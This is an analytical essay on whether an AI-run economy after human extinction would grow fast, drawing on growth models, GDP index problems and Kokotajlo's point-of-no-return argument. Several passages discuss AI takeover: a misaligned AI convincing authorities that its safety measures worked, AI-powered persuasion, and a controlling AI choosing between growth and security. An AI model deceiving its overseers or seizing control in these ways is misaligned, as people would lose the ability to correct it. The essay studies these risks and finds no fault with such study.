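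## Whether a machine economy would grow fast

Disputes over how to measure a machine economy matter only if that economy grows. The argument that it would grow fast assumes that AI able to replace human labour makes very fast growth possible, and that whoever controls such AI will use it for growth. Growth theory supports the first assumption fairly well. The second depends on what the controllers want, which economists have studied much less.

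### Growth when labour can be manufactured

An input is accumulable if an economy can get more of it by investing its own output, as it can with factories. Workers in rich countries are not accumulable, because extra output no longer leads to extra children. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson argues that this is why growth stopped accelerating. Until about 1880, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families began to have fewer children as they got richer, which ended this feedback loop. AI systems that could do people's work would restore it, since an economy can spend its output on building more of them.

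Let K be the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI systems, and Y the yearly output. If the economy invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

g = sY/K − δ

Growth therefore depends on what happens to output per machine, Y/K, as machines accumulate.

With a fixed number of human workers, output per machine falls as machines are added. A standard formula is Y = BK^α, where Y is output, K is the stock of machines, B stands for the workforce and its technology, and α is about one third. Ten times as many machines then produce only about 2.2 times as much, because there are too few people to work with them. Growth slows until investment only replaces worn-out machines, and only better technology can keep output growing.

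If machines can do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much, and the formula becomes Y = AK. In *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose a machine can build half a machine a year and 5% of machines wear out each year. An economy that invests 20% of its output grows by 5% a year (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05), and one that invests 80% grows by 35%. Neither economy's growth rate falls as it gets bigger. If technology also improves, A rises and growth accelerates.

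Growth accelerates further if the machines do the research too. Erdil and Besiroglu use the formula Y = AK^β, in which research raises the level of technology, A, but ideas get harder to find as technology advances. They use an estimate for the US economy that 1% more research effort eventually raises technology by about 0.32%. If β is 1, doubling the machines doubles output directly, and the doubled research effort eventually raises it by another 25%, to about 2.5 times its original level.

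| Who does the work | Output after machines double | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people, with machines | 1.26 times as large | Falls towards zero unless technology improves |
| Machines | 2 times as large | Constant unless technology improves |
| Machines, which also do the research | About 2.5 times as large, after research has had its effect | Accelerates |

Erdil and Besiroglu show that acceleration requires β + 0.32 to exceed 1, so growth can accelerate with β as low as about 0.68, even though the machines then face some diminishing returns. In the formula, output then reaches infinity within a finite time. No real economy could do that, so the formula must stop applying at some point. *Data-Driven Automation* (June 2026) models an economy that automates more tasks as it accumulates data. Output in this model also becomes unbounded in finite time if the economy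 accumulates capital as well. Without new capital, growth eventually stops.

Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone is a much less reliable source of fast growth than automating production. With a constant population and the usual estimates, it could cause a burst of progress but would not sustain even steady exponential growth. The difference is crucial after extinction because an AI that could do all research but no physical work might transform an economy full of people, but would have nobody left to make chips or repair power lines.

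In another of their cases, rapid growth requires only that machines can build machines, even if people are still needed to make consumer goods. This helps the argument because a machine economy would have no human consumers and so would not need those goods.

### Digital workers and computing power

Erdil and Besiroglu also ask how cheap AI workers would have to be if technology stood still. In their model, the economy divides its investment between ordinary capital and AI systems, each of which does the work of one person and costs c dollars. Output grows by more than 30% a year if

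c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

They estimate c at $15,000, from recent hardware prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The economy would then have to save about 20% of its output, which is normal for Western countries. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, c is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything. They also leave out robot bodies and assume that machines wear out slowly. If about 30% of the machines wore out each year, the required saving rate would double to 40%.

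An AI with no people to feed could save far more than 20% of its output, and that extra investment can make up for expensive machines. By the same formula, an economy that invested 90% of its output would grow by more than 30% even if each AI worker cost nearly $130,000.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Some of the objections they consider, such as regulation and a preference for goods made by people, would no longer apply after extinction. They also raise a difficulty with their own model. If AI consumption does not count towards GWP, extra AI workers raise output only by increasing what each person consumes, which may be harder than supplying a growing population. This difficulty would not apply after extinction either, if the measure of output included what AI systems use.

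The economist Pascual Restrepo gets a simpler formula for an economy that runs on computing power, or compute. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that enough compute can do any kind of work and that compute keeps growing. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that growth stalls unless the economy does more and more of it. Other work, such as arts and crafts, is supplementary. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the rest. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

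Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace its human workers, and A is the output from each unit of compute. Output is linear in compute, and people add to it without changing how much each unit of compute produces. If people die out, H falls to zero and output is AQ, which grows at the same rate as compute.

When some of the compute does research, output grows faster than compute. If we again assume that 1% more research raises technology by about a third of a percent, compute has to grow by only about 22% a year for output to grow by 30% a year. In Restrepo's model, output can accelerate without limit only if compute does, and the growth of compute is taken as given, so Restrepo does not predict an automatic explosion in output.

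In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question that assumption. Annual growth in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, although the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer. Thompson et al. want future models to explain how the economy produces compute. They also doubt that compute can replace athletes, since people watch sport partly to see other people compete.

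*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly sets aside a group of "human-essential" tasks. The effect of extinction would depend on why those tasks needed people. Losing athletes wouldn't matter because no one would be left to watch them, but if only people could maintain chip factories, the machine economy would decline.

### Von Neumann's expanding economy

In an economy without human customers, producers could buy each other's output, as they do in a model that the mathematician John von Neumann presented in 1932. This addresses a common doubt about whether such an economy could grow, which is that nobody would buy what it makes. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (reprinted in 1971), producers make goods mainly from other goods, often in a circle where, for example, two goods each help to make the other. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic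 Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model does not distinguish producers from consumers. Each production process sells its output and spends all the proceeds on inputs for the next period.

The von Neumann model was an odd description of a human economy. *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* (Zalai, 2004) lists its assumptions: workers' food counts as an input, like fuel, all income beyond the necessities of life is reinvested, and labour can expand without limit. The economist Tjalling Koopmans cited von Neumann's paper as proof that important contributions can come from "a paper that is not very good economics". But these assumptions would suit a machine economy, in which factories make the workers.

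Consider an economy with two goods, robots and energy, and suppose that making them uses up these amounts:

| To make | Robots | Units of energy |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One unit of energy | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The economy starts with 100 robots and 100 units of energy. If it puts everything into production, the numbers of robots (r) and units of energy (e) it can make satisfy

0.5r + 0.2e = 100
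0.4r + 0.3e = 100

The solution is r = e = 100/0.7, or about 143 of each. Both stocks have grown by 43%, and the economy can do the same again in the next period. This is also the fastest growth rate it can sustain.

Both industries earn the same return only if a robot is worth two units of energy. If energy costs $1 a unit and robots cost $2 each, the inputs for a robot cost $1.40 (0.5 × $2 + 0.4 × $1) and those for a unit of energy cost $0.70. Each industry therefore makes a 43% profit and spends it on expansion. Nobody consumes anything, so GDP is all investment.

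Robots and energy both grow by 43% here, so every price index gives a growth rate of 43%, whatever its weights. A forecaster would therefore not need to know what the AI in charge valued.

Growth slows if the controllers take a share of both goods for other purposes, such as paperclips, monuments or defence. If they take 10% of output, the economy ends up with 0.9/0.7 times what it started with, and growth falls to about 29%. If they take 30%, growth stops.

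Morishima's *Economic Expansion and the Interest Rate in Generalized von Neumann Models* (1960) formally added consumption to the model. The HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* derives the rule g = r(1 − c), where r is now the rate of profit and c is the share of profits that owners consume. In the example, 10% of output is a third of profits, so growth falls by a third.

The annual growth rate depends as much on the length of a period as on the share consumed. Growth of 43% a period exceeds 30% a year only if the economy can replace and expand its stock within about sixteen months. If a period lasts two years, growth is about 20% a year even with full reinvestment. Because the inputs are invented, the example shows that an economy without consumers can grow, but not how fast a real one would.

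### Weak demand while people own the economy

Von Neumann assumed that owners reinvest their profits. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas considers what happens if they do not. Imas describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Each owner eats ten fish and ten coconuts a day and wants no more. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so output falls.

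Imas then puts numbers on a similar economy. Before automation, workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents. On average, people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend $38 regardless of income. Output in the simplest version equals what people spend, so

Y = 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100

After automation, workers receive only 5% of income, and average spending falls to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Cheaper goods raise the fixed spending to $40, but output is only 40/(1 − 0.235), or about $52. The economy shrinks by nearly half even though it could produce much more.

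The simplest version leaves out investment, but if owners put their savings into new machines, those purchases also count as demand. Imas finds that investment would have to rise from 15% of output to over 50% to keep output at 100, which he considers unrealistic without many more profitable projects. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to encourage that much investment, output drops to about 37.

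Imas concludes that output probably won't shrink. For output to shrink, labour's share of income would have to collapse, the rich would have to run out of things to want, and governments would have to do nothing to restore people's incomes. But he expects weak demand to slow growth. While people own the economy, that could delay growth from reaching the threshold, even if the technology for 30% growth already exists.

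Imas's owners stop building because they build machines in order to sell to consumers. An AI that wants more computers for itself can build factories without expecting anybody to buy from them, so this kind of slump would probably end if such an AI took over. But an AI can also resemble the owners on the island, who have all the fish and coconuts they want.

### Whether the controllers would choose growth

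If people stay in control, they may decide against fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent it, because almost every government would have to keep strict limits in place for decades even though each could gain a great deal by breaking them. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers got both out of the country. England was protecting its own lead from countries that wanted to catch up, so a worldwide agreement to avoid a shared danger might last longer. But even a fifty-year ban would not affect the claim that growth will come eventually.

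If AI systems are in control, the main reason to expect growth is that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. Similarly, *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) describes "turnpike theorems", which show that in von Neumann's model the best path for an economy nearly coincides with the path of fastest expansion. They are named after the way drivers on a long journey take the motorway even if it is not the direct route. An AI that aimed to produce paperclips in a thousand years and one that aimed to produce theorems might therefore build much the same economy for most of that time, and differ mainly near the end, when each turned its factories to its own goal.

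An AI with limited wants might not make the economy grow fast. If its only goal is to keep one data centre running, it needs a power supply, spare parts and a few factories, and it may have no use for an economy larger than the human one. According to Trammell and Korinek, saving could fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth if owners' willingness to postpone consumption for a higher return disappears quickly enough as they get richer, but not if it stays about the same. That willingness might disappear quickly enough in an AI that already has nearly everything it wants.

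Even this AI might keep building, because a second data centre and more spare parts would make it more certain of achieving its goal. But each addition would be worth less than the last, and at some point building more would not be worth the effort. The output would also be hard to value, since additional goods would be worth almost nothing to the AI.

An AI that puts security first has reasons both to grow and not to grow. If it faces rivals, it needs factories to make weapons and replace losses, and falling behind could be fatal. But weapons do not make more robots, so in the two-good economy, spending 20% of output on defence would cut growth from 43% to 14% a period. An AI without rivals might see growth as a danger, because new factories need new AI systems to run them, and these could develop goals of their own. It might prefer a small, well-protected economy that it can supervise closely.

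Competition among several AI systems makes growth more likely. If one of them controls 10% of output and expands by 43% a period while the others do not grow, total output grows by only 4% at first. After about nine periods, the expanding AI produces more than 70% of output and total growth passes 30%. The others could prevent this by force or agreement. If a single AI controls everything from the start, which Growiec and Prettner consider the most likely kind of takeover, growth depends on that AI's goals.

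The second premise is therefore more doubtful than the first. It is plausible for an AI with open-ended goals and for a group of competing systems, but there is little basis for estimating how likely either is. A forecast that includes growth after extinction needs to assign some probability to a machine economy that could grow fast but does not.

### Damage and physical limits

Controllers who want growth also need an industrial base to start from. In the two-good economy, making either robots or energy requires both. If a war destroyed 90% of the energy and left the robots intact, the economy could recover by using the remaining energy to make more, but if the war destroyed all the energy, the robots could make nothing. A real economy has thousands of such inputs, and a machine economy would have to replace any that it lost. Recovery therefore depends more on whether the surviving parts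 can still reproduce one another than on what fraction of the factories survives.

Extinction would also remove most of the workforce, even if it left every building standing. Several billion people have jobs, while Trammell and Korinek estimate that the stock of Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. If people died before AI systems had replaced most workers, the machine economy would begin with a tiny fraction of the old labour force, and few of its workers would have bodies. It might still grow fast, but it would first have to recover from the collapse.

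Natural resources also constrain growth, because an economy cannot make more land. Trammell and Korinek examine a case in which land and other fixed resources always receive a constant share of income. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technological improvement divided by that share. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, output grows by 30% a year when the share is 5%, but by only 15% when it is 10%. They put the present share below 5%, so growth might reach the threshold despite fixed resources, but only narrowly at ordinary rates of technical progress.

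The limit is stricter if nothing can substitute for a resource. Adding machines then helps little without more of that resource, and output can grow only as fast as technology gets more out of the supply. Thompson and colleagues give rare earth minerals as a possible example. In response to this kind of worry, Trammell and Korinek argue that the metals are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so an economy with enough energy could extract and refine them.

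A machine economy could cross the threshold long before it ran out of energy or land. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would match the supply from sunlight in a little over thirty years. Erdil and Besiroglu add that cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

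The speed of construction may limit growth more than the supply of resources does. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China's growth reached about 15% in its best years, so the threshold is only about twice a rate that a large economy has already achieved. But China could buy machinery from richer countries, while a machine economy would have to build its own.

Fast growth must end eventually. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's compute could rise from about 10²¹ operations a second to 10⁵⁴ in the very long run. At 30% a year, compute would reach that level in only about 290 years. An economy confined to the Earth would probably reach its limits within decades, after crossing the threshold.

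## How new goods and the choice of prices change the measured growth rate

In von Neumann's economy every product grows at the same rate, so every price index gives the same real growth rate. When products grow at different rates, real growth depends on how buyers divide their spending, most of which may go to products whose output hardly grows. Trammell has an example in which machines take over all production and output of the original good soars, but real GDP ends up growing more slowly than it did before automation.

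### A new good that takes most of the spending

Trammell's example has two goods, a fixed population and no investment. Everyone's preferences take the form

U = ln x₁ + x₂

Here U is utility, a number that is higher for outcomes people prefer, x₁ is the quantity of an old good and x₂ is the quantity of a new one. An extra unit of the new good always adds 1 to utility. An extra unit of the old good adds 1/x₁, which halves each time x₁ doubles.

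At first only the old good exists. Its output, x₁, grows by 2% a year, and so does GDP. When x₁ reaches 1, an invention automates all production and makes the new good possible, at the same price as the old one. For the next 14 years, productivity in both industries grows at 30% a year. All the extra capacity goes into the new good, because another unit of the old good would add less to utility than a unit of the new good at the same price. After 14 years people consume 1 unit of the old good and about 66 of the new one, so the old good takes 1/67 of spending.

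From then on, output of the old good doubles every year, while output of the new good stays the same. The shares of spending do not change, because people buy each good until the last dollar spent on either adds the same utility. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, this means that

(1/x₁)/p₁ = 1/p₂, so p₁x₁ = p₂

Spending on the old good (p₁x₁) always equals the price of one unit of the new good. People buy 66 units of the new good, so the old one gets 1/67 of their spending however much of it they consume. Each time its quantity doubles, its relative price halves. Real growth is then

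(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5% a year

Without the new good, growth would have been 100% a year. Yet the new good has made people better off, because they could have ignored it.

When the new good arrives, nobody wants any at its initial price, so the index leaves out no benefit. The cause here is therefore different from the known problem that statisticians miss some of the benefit of new products, especially free ones.

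GDP growth crosses the 30% threshold during the 14-year boom, so the example does not refute the claim that it would eventually do so. But the example shows that a forecaster can learn very little about how fast technology is improving from GDP growth of 1.5% a year. If growth in the old good accelerated, GDP growth would rise by only one sixty-seventh as much. The old good would have to grow by about 2,000% a year to bring GDP growth back to 30%.

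Trammell points out that if the utility of the old good instead has an upper limit, measured growth can fall to zero even if growth in that good keeps accelerating. With the utility function 1 − 1/x₁, for example, each doubling of the quantity cuts the value of an extra unit to a quarter, so spending on the good halves. After ten doublings, its share has fallen from 1 in 67 to roughly 1 in 68,000, and another doubling adds almost nothing to GDP. Trammell suspects that people's utility from today's goods does have a limit, and that new goods have raised it many times in the past.

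### Base-year prices and chained prices

The measured growth in Trammell's example also depends on which year's prices the statisticians use. Over the ten years after the boom, output of the old good rises 1,024-fold and output of the new good stays at 66 units.

| Prices used | Real GDP after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|
| Prices in the first year | about 1,630 |
| Chained, with weights updated every year | about 112 |
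| Prices in the last year | about 101.5 |

As with the computers and oranges, using first-year prices pushes measured growth towards that of the faster-growing good, which here grows 100% a year. At final-year prices, the old good is so cheap that its enormous increase adds little to measured growth. The American chain index gives about 1.1% a year, slightly less than the simple formula gives, because output changes so much within each year.

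The AI safety researcher John Wentworth discusses the same effect in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021). American real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, which seemed far too little to Wentworth given laptops, smartphones and streaming music. The measured growth is this low because recent prices give little weight to things that are cheap now, even if people in 1960 would have paid a fortune for them. Wentworth concludes that real GDP growth mostly tracks the production of goods that technology has *not* revolutionised. Even a massive jump in AI might leave the GDP curve smooth, because something would remain expensive and dominate the index. He gives paintings by the old masters as an example, but adds that their price could fall if no humans were left to want them.

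This description fits last-year prices best. Chaining gives a good more weight in the years before it becomes cheap, but Wentworth thinks the description is still roughly right over long periods.

A reader of Wentworth's post objected that GDP should give these goods little weight. The reader's example was wine made in 2058, which nobody can buy at any price today but which will cost a few dollars in 2058. That is in effect an infinite fall in price, but nobody would call it a revolution. The reader also showed that if people always spend a fixed share of their income on each good, real GDP tracks their utility perfectly, however far some prices fall. Wentworth largely accepted the mathematics but wanted a measure for predicting the course of AI, which need not be a good measure of what consumers gain.

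Wentworth prefers to value future output at today's prices when judging how strange the future will look to people today. Trammell disagrees, because GDP at this year's prices could grow enormously without the world looking very different if somebody found a way to make caviar very cheaply and built a car that runs on it. Jess Riedel gives a more realistic example in a comment on Trammell's post. A transistor cost perhaps $1,000 in 1949, and factories now make nearly 10²¹ a year. At the 1949 price, a year's production would be worth almost 10²⁴ dollars, about ten billion times the output of the whole world economy.

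A new product's effect on GDP also depends on how expensive it is at first. Another reader of Wentworth's post imagines a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If the pill starts out very expensive and gradually becomes cheaper, people spend a lot on it while its output is growing, so GDP rises a lot. If it is almost free from the first day, it adds little to GDP and may even reduce it by putting much of the healthcare industry out of business.

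### Goods that are hard to improve

People have shifted their spending in this way many times. When refrigerators became cheap, households spent the money they saved on things like holidays and medical treatment, rather than on ten refrigerators. The goods that are hardest to produce more efficiently take up a growing share of total spending, and economists call the resulting drag on growth Baumol's cost disease.

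The economist Benjamin Jones made this a central objection in a review of Davidson's report. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. But corn is now so cheap that such feats hardly affect GDP, and agriculture has shrunk from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. Calculations per dollar have grown by more than 30% a year without any acceleration in the economy as a whole. It still takes a long time to cross town or mend a broken leg. Self-driving cars would not shorten trips across town much, since adding more of them does not make any of them faster and could make traffic worse.

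The size of the effect depends on how easily cheap things can replace expensive ones, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose AI makes half of all the economy's tasks free and leaves the other half as they were. In the standard formula, if σ is below 1, output is multiplied by

2^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones put the gain at 50%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.37. Davidson replied that a standard value is two thirds, which makes output four times as large. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. A 19% gain could not reach the threshold of 30% annual growth even if it all came in one year, while a fourfold gain could sustain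 30% growth for about five years.

Jones's bottlenecks exist because there are tasks that AI cannot do, or cannot do more of just by adding machines. In Trammell's example, machines can produce everything, and growth still slows. Riedel replied that the mechanism is still Baumol's. If the new good had always been available but nobody had wanted it at its price, growth would slow when people became rich enough to start buying it, with or without automation. Riedel sees no particular reason for this to happen just when AI arrives, and so considers past growth a reasonable guide.

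Trammell accepted the first point but not the second. A technology that can automate all existing work will probably also let people produce goods they never otherwise would have. And at 30% a year the economy soon becomes thousands of times larger, so tastes could change a lot along the way. Trammell did not think this was likely to outweigh the effect of faster production, and noted that new goods could also speed up growth if their output grew faster than average.

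### Growth and prosperity on different technology paths

Trammell's 2026 essay turns the example into a general criticism of GDP. Real consumption growth consistently measures how well off people are if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, meaning that people with twice the income buy twice as much of everything. Real preferences are not homothetic, since Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his money on basic food than a starving person does.

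Without these conditions, real GDP depends on the order of events as well as on what the economy produces. Suppose food output grows by 5% a year, and then somebody invents the string quartet, whose output grows by 1%. If there is a limit to how much utility people can get from each, they gradually shift their spending to quartets, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets then disappear, GDP falls, because the economy has lost something that took up much of its spending. Real GDP is now lower than if nobody had invented quartets, even though people have the same amount of food.

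This complicates the previous-peak rule, which compares levels of output that may be decades apart. Two machine economies with identical factories and products could have different measured output relative to the old human peak because one of them had previously made and then abandoned some other good.

GDP is still a good guide to which of two countries is richer today, or whether a country is richer than it was a century ago, but Trammell claims it is a poor guide to which of two possible futures is better. He imagines a world that could invent one good whose output would grow by 5% a year, two goods growing by 2.5% each, or five growing by 1% each. In this example, having more goods makes people better off but slows GDP growth. Growth could slow in this way if a fixed number of researchers had to divide their time among more products.

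In Trammell's most extreme example, output of every good eventually becomes infinite, but the GDP growth rate never changes. Each good becomes cheaper at an accelerating rate until it is free, and people keep moving their spending to goods that are not free yet. The goods whose output grows fastest therefore have the smallest shares of spending, and those shares are exactly small enough to keep GDP growth constant. Trammell compares this to the way people can now read unlimited copies of the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, but spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

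The model's annual growth rate is 4 divided by the number of years between when people first buy a good and when it becomes free. If that takes 133 years, GDP grows by about 3% a year forever. If it takes 13 years, GDP grows by about 30% a year. AI could therefore create endless abundance without changing measured growth, but only if it did not shorten this period.

### How likely Trammell thinks fast growth is

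In 2025, Trammell thought it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10% a year, the rate of the East Asian booms, and he considered radically faster growth plausible.

The 2026 essay gives two reasons. The first is that robots that build robots could multiply extremely fast. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold a year, and Trammell sees no reason why machines with a whole industrial supply chain should be slower. The second is that AI could do whatever people would have done without it, only faster. If it worked at 100 times human speed, a thousand years of inventions and new products could arrive in ten years. In the book example, growth rises only if the whole sequence of new goods speeds up in this way.

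Against this, Trammell gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds GDP growth to no more than ten times today's rate. If nothing does, he still gives a one in four chance that growth peaks below that level for other reasons. Together these come to

1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

Ten times today's rate is about 30%, so Trammell puts the odds that peak growth exceeds the usual threshold at about even. By "peak" he means a rate that lasts until output has grown roughly tenfold, which takes nearly nine years at 30%. The chance of a single year above the threshold is therefore higher than his estimate. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) had put the chance that human-level AI would lead to such growth at more than one in three.

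### Growth in AI GDP depends on what the AI wants

Several of the scarce things on Trammell's list (natural beaches, historical artefacts and "the human touch") matter only because people want them. He notes that a ban on renting beaches or employing people would make real GDP explode again, even though people would be worse off. Human extinction would have a similar effect on real GDP. In his reply to Benjamin Jones, Davidson suggested that AI GDP could plausibly grow by 30% a year for longer than human GDP.

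But AI systems could want scarce things of their own. Suppose a single AI controls an economy that produces computers and a rare crystal. Computer output doubles every year, while crystal output never changes. If the goods are valued at shadow prices, the AI's spending shares follow from its preferences.

| What the AI wants | Share of spending on computers | Growth of AI GDP per year |
|---|---|---|
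| Only computers | 100% | 100% |
| Both goods, with half its spending on each | 50% | 50% |
| Both, with the preferences in Trammell's 2025 example and 66 crystals a year | 1/67 | 1.5% |
| A limited number of computers and as many crystals as possible | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

The factories are the same in every row, so even a forecaster who knew everything about the AI's technology could not say whether its economy would cross the threshold without knowing something about its goals. The claim that growth would *eventually* be very fast therefore depends on an assumption about preferences as well as technology.

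A paperclip maximiser is the easiest case. With a single AI, there is no disagreement about prices, and if paperclips are all it ultimately wants, no new consumer good can shift its spending away from them. Its GDP would track its success almost perfectly, whereas human GDP has never tracked people's success that closely. An AI with more varied tastes would be harder to predict.

Riedel thinks the assumption about preferences is mild. Riedel expects rapid growth as long as some people "want to build Jupiter brains and explore Andromeda" and do not put nearly all their effort into goals with an upper limit. A Jupiter brain is a planet-sized computer. Riedel argues that slow growth after such a technological leap would imply something very odd about what "the beings controlling the economy" want.

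Unlimited wants do not guarantee fast growth, however. People never tire of the new good in Trammell's example, and growth slows because they want more of it but cannot speed up its production. Jupiter brains would probably support fast growth, since an economy can keep making more computers until it runs short of materials or energy. But an AI that cared mainly about exploring Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, could spend most of its resources on a project that produced nothing new for millions of years. Fast growth also requires the agents with unlimited projects to account for a large enough share of all spending.

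An AI's preferences probably matter least while it is still building up its economy, because the early stages would look much the same for most open-ended goals. Growth could pass 30% during that build-up and slow later, as it does in Trammell's example. The argument for eventual fast growth requires only one year of growth above 30%. It fails if the AI already has enough capacity when it takes over, or if the inputs it needs to expand are slow to produce.

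Base-year prices would avoid the problem, since any product whose output kept growing by more than 30% a year would eventually dominate the index, regardless of the AI's preferences. But crossing the 30% threshold would then mean very little. Trammell rejects base-year weights because they would count turning the oceans into orange juice as an economic explosion, even though the result would only be a strange world with free orange juice for people on the beach.

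## How long fast growth might lag behind the loss of human control

Even if forecasters agreed on whose prices to use and were sure that a machine economy would grow, the argument's fifth premise would remain in doubt. This premise is that forecasters can infer when transformative AI arrived from the year in which output crosses the threshold. To do so, they need to know how long AI takes to speed up growth. Past technologies give some idea of the delay while people are in charge, but nobody has ever observed an economy without people.

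### Two effects of AI, each with its own delay

For people trying to reduce the risk from AI, the date that matters most is the point of no return. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines this as the day they lose the ability to reduce that risk significantly. That day can come before any AI governs anything. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still cut off from the outside world, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon build and release their own. The conquest might take years, but it is already too late to prevent. In another example, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development. In a third, AI-powered persuasion has made politics so tribal that governments no longer take warnings seriously. People may also lose influence gradually over several years, so that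 no single day is the point of no return.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that AI causes both faster growth and the point of no return, when people lose their influence, but through different sets of capabilities and after different delays. The two dates can therefore be years apart unless the capabilities arrive together and the delays are similar. He thinks the point of no return will probably come first, but accepts that it could come at the same time as faster growth or years later.

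Suppose AI that could automate most work arrives in 2030, and firms need five years to install enough of it to speed up growth. AI that could seize control arrives in 2033 and needs one year to do it. People then lose control in 2034, a year before growth speeds up, even though the economically useful AI came first. If firms needed only two years, growth would speed up in 2032, two years before people lost control.

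Kokotajlo gives several reasons why losing control might take less time, or less advanced AI, than transforming the economy. One is that a single brilliant AI could be the power behind a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day to run, while automating the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers. Another is that conquest can be quicker than an economic boom. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, but a boom requires people to design and test new products and then build factories for them. At first, a misaligned AI might only have to convince the authorities that its safety measures had worked, and many respected people would already be telling them so.

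People could also cause the point of no return themselves, for example if a government that dismissed the risks used weaker AI to win the argument about them. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it, which would slow growth without reducing the danger. Kokotajlo adds that dozens of governments and other actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can noticeably speed up world growth.

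These scenarios show that the point of no return could come before fast growth, but they are weaker evidence that it probably will. One could also list scenarios in which companies sell useful AI widely for years before any system can threaten human control. Kokotajlo's more modest conclusion, that growth is a noisy guide to the point of no return, requires only that both kinds of scenario are plausible.

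### Conquest before the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo's historical precedent for this lag is the expansion of the European empires. By 1700, in his account, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. The people they had conquered could do little to reverse this. But world output still seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and world growth did not pick up much until about 1850.

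That puts about 150 years between the conquests and fast growth. Christiano has described a slow AI takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the gap would shrink to between 1.5 and 15 years.

Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population, for example, had been growing at about 0.14% a year. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. Somebody watching the leading economies, and not just the world total, could therefore have seen signs of the acceleration much earlier.

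Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and concluded that the precedent gave less support than he had thought to a long gap between growth and the point of no return. He still thinks it shows that dramatic changes in power can come early in an economic acceleration. The analogy is loose, as he acknowledges, since it is not clear what in the history of European expansion would correspond to a failure of AI alignment.

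### How slowly earlier technologies raised productivity

Better evidence for a long delay comes from general-purpose technologies, such as steam and electricity, which change many industries at once. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, the steam technologies behind the American industrial revolution took nearly 50 years to show up in productivity statistics. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see computers everywhere except in those statistics.

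*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares how quickly several technologies developed. Electricity took fourteen years to get from breakthrough to first usable product, the Niagara transmission line of 1896. Computing took six years, as did AI if counted from the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 to the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Computing and AI then each took about four more years to reach a mass standard, the IBM PC and ChatGPT. Although new technologies now reach a first product sooner than electricity did, firms still adopt them later than individual workers do. The paper also cites a study of Danish records by the economists Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no effect of AI on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

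Part of the delay comes from measurement. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that firms adopting a general-purpose technology also have to make other investments, many of them intangible, which national accounts measure poorly. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later, when the investments pay off. Adjusting for the intangible investments that went with computers and software raises the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. That is about half of one year's growth at the 30% threshold, so errors of this size could not hide a boom for long.

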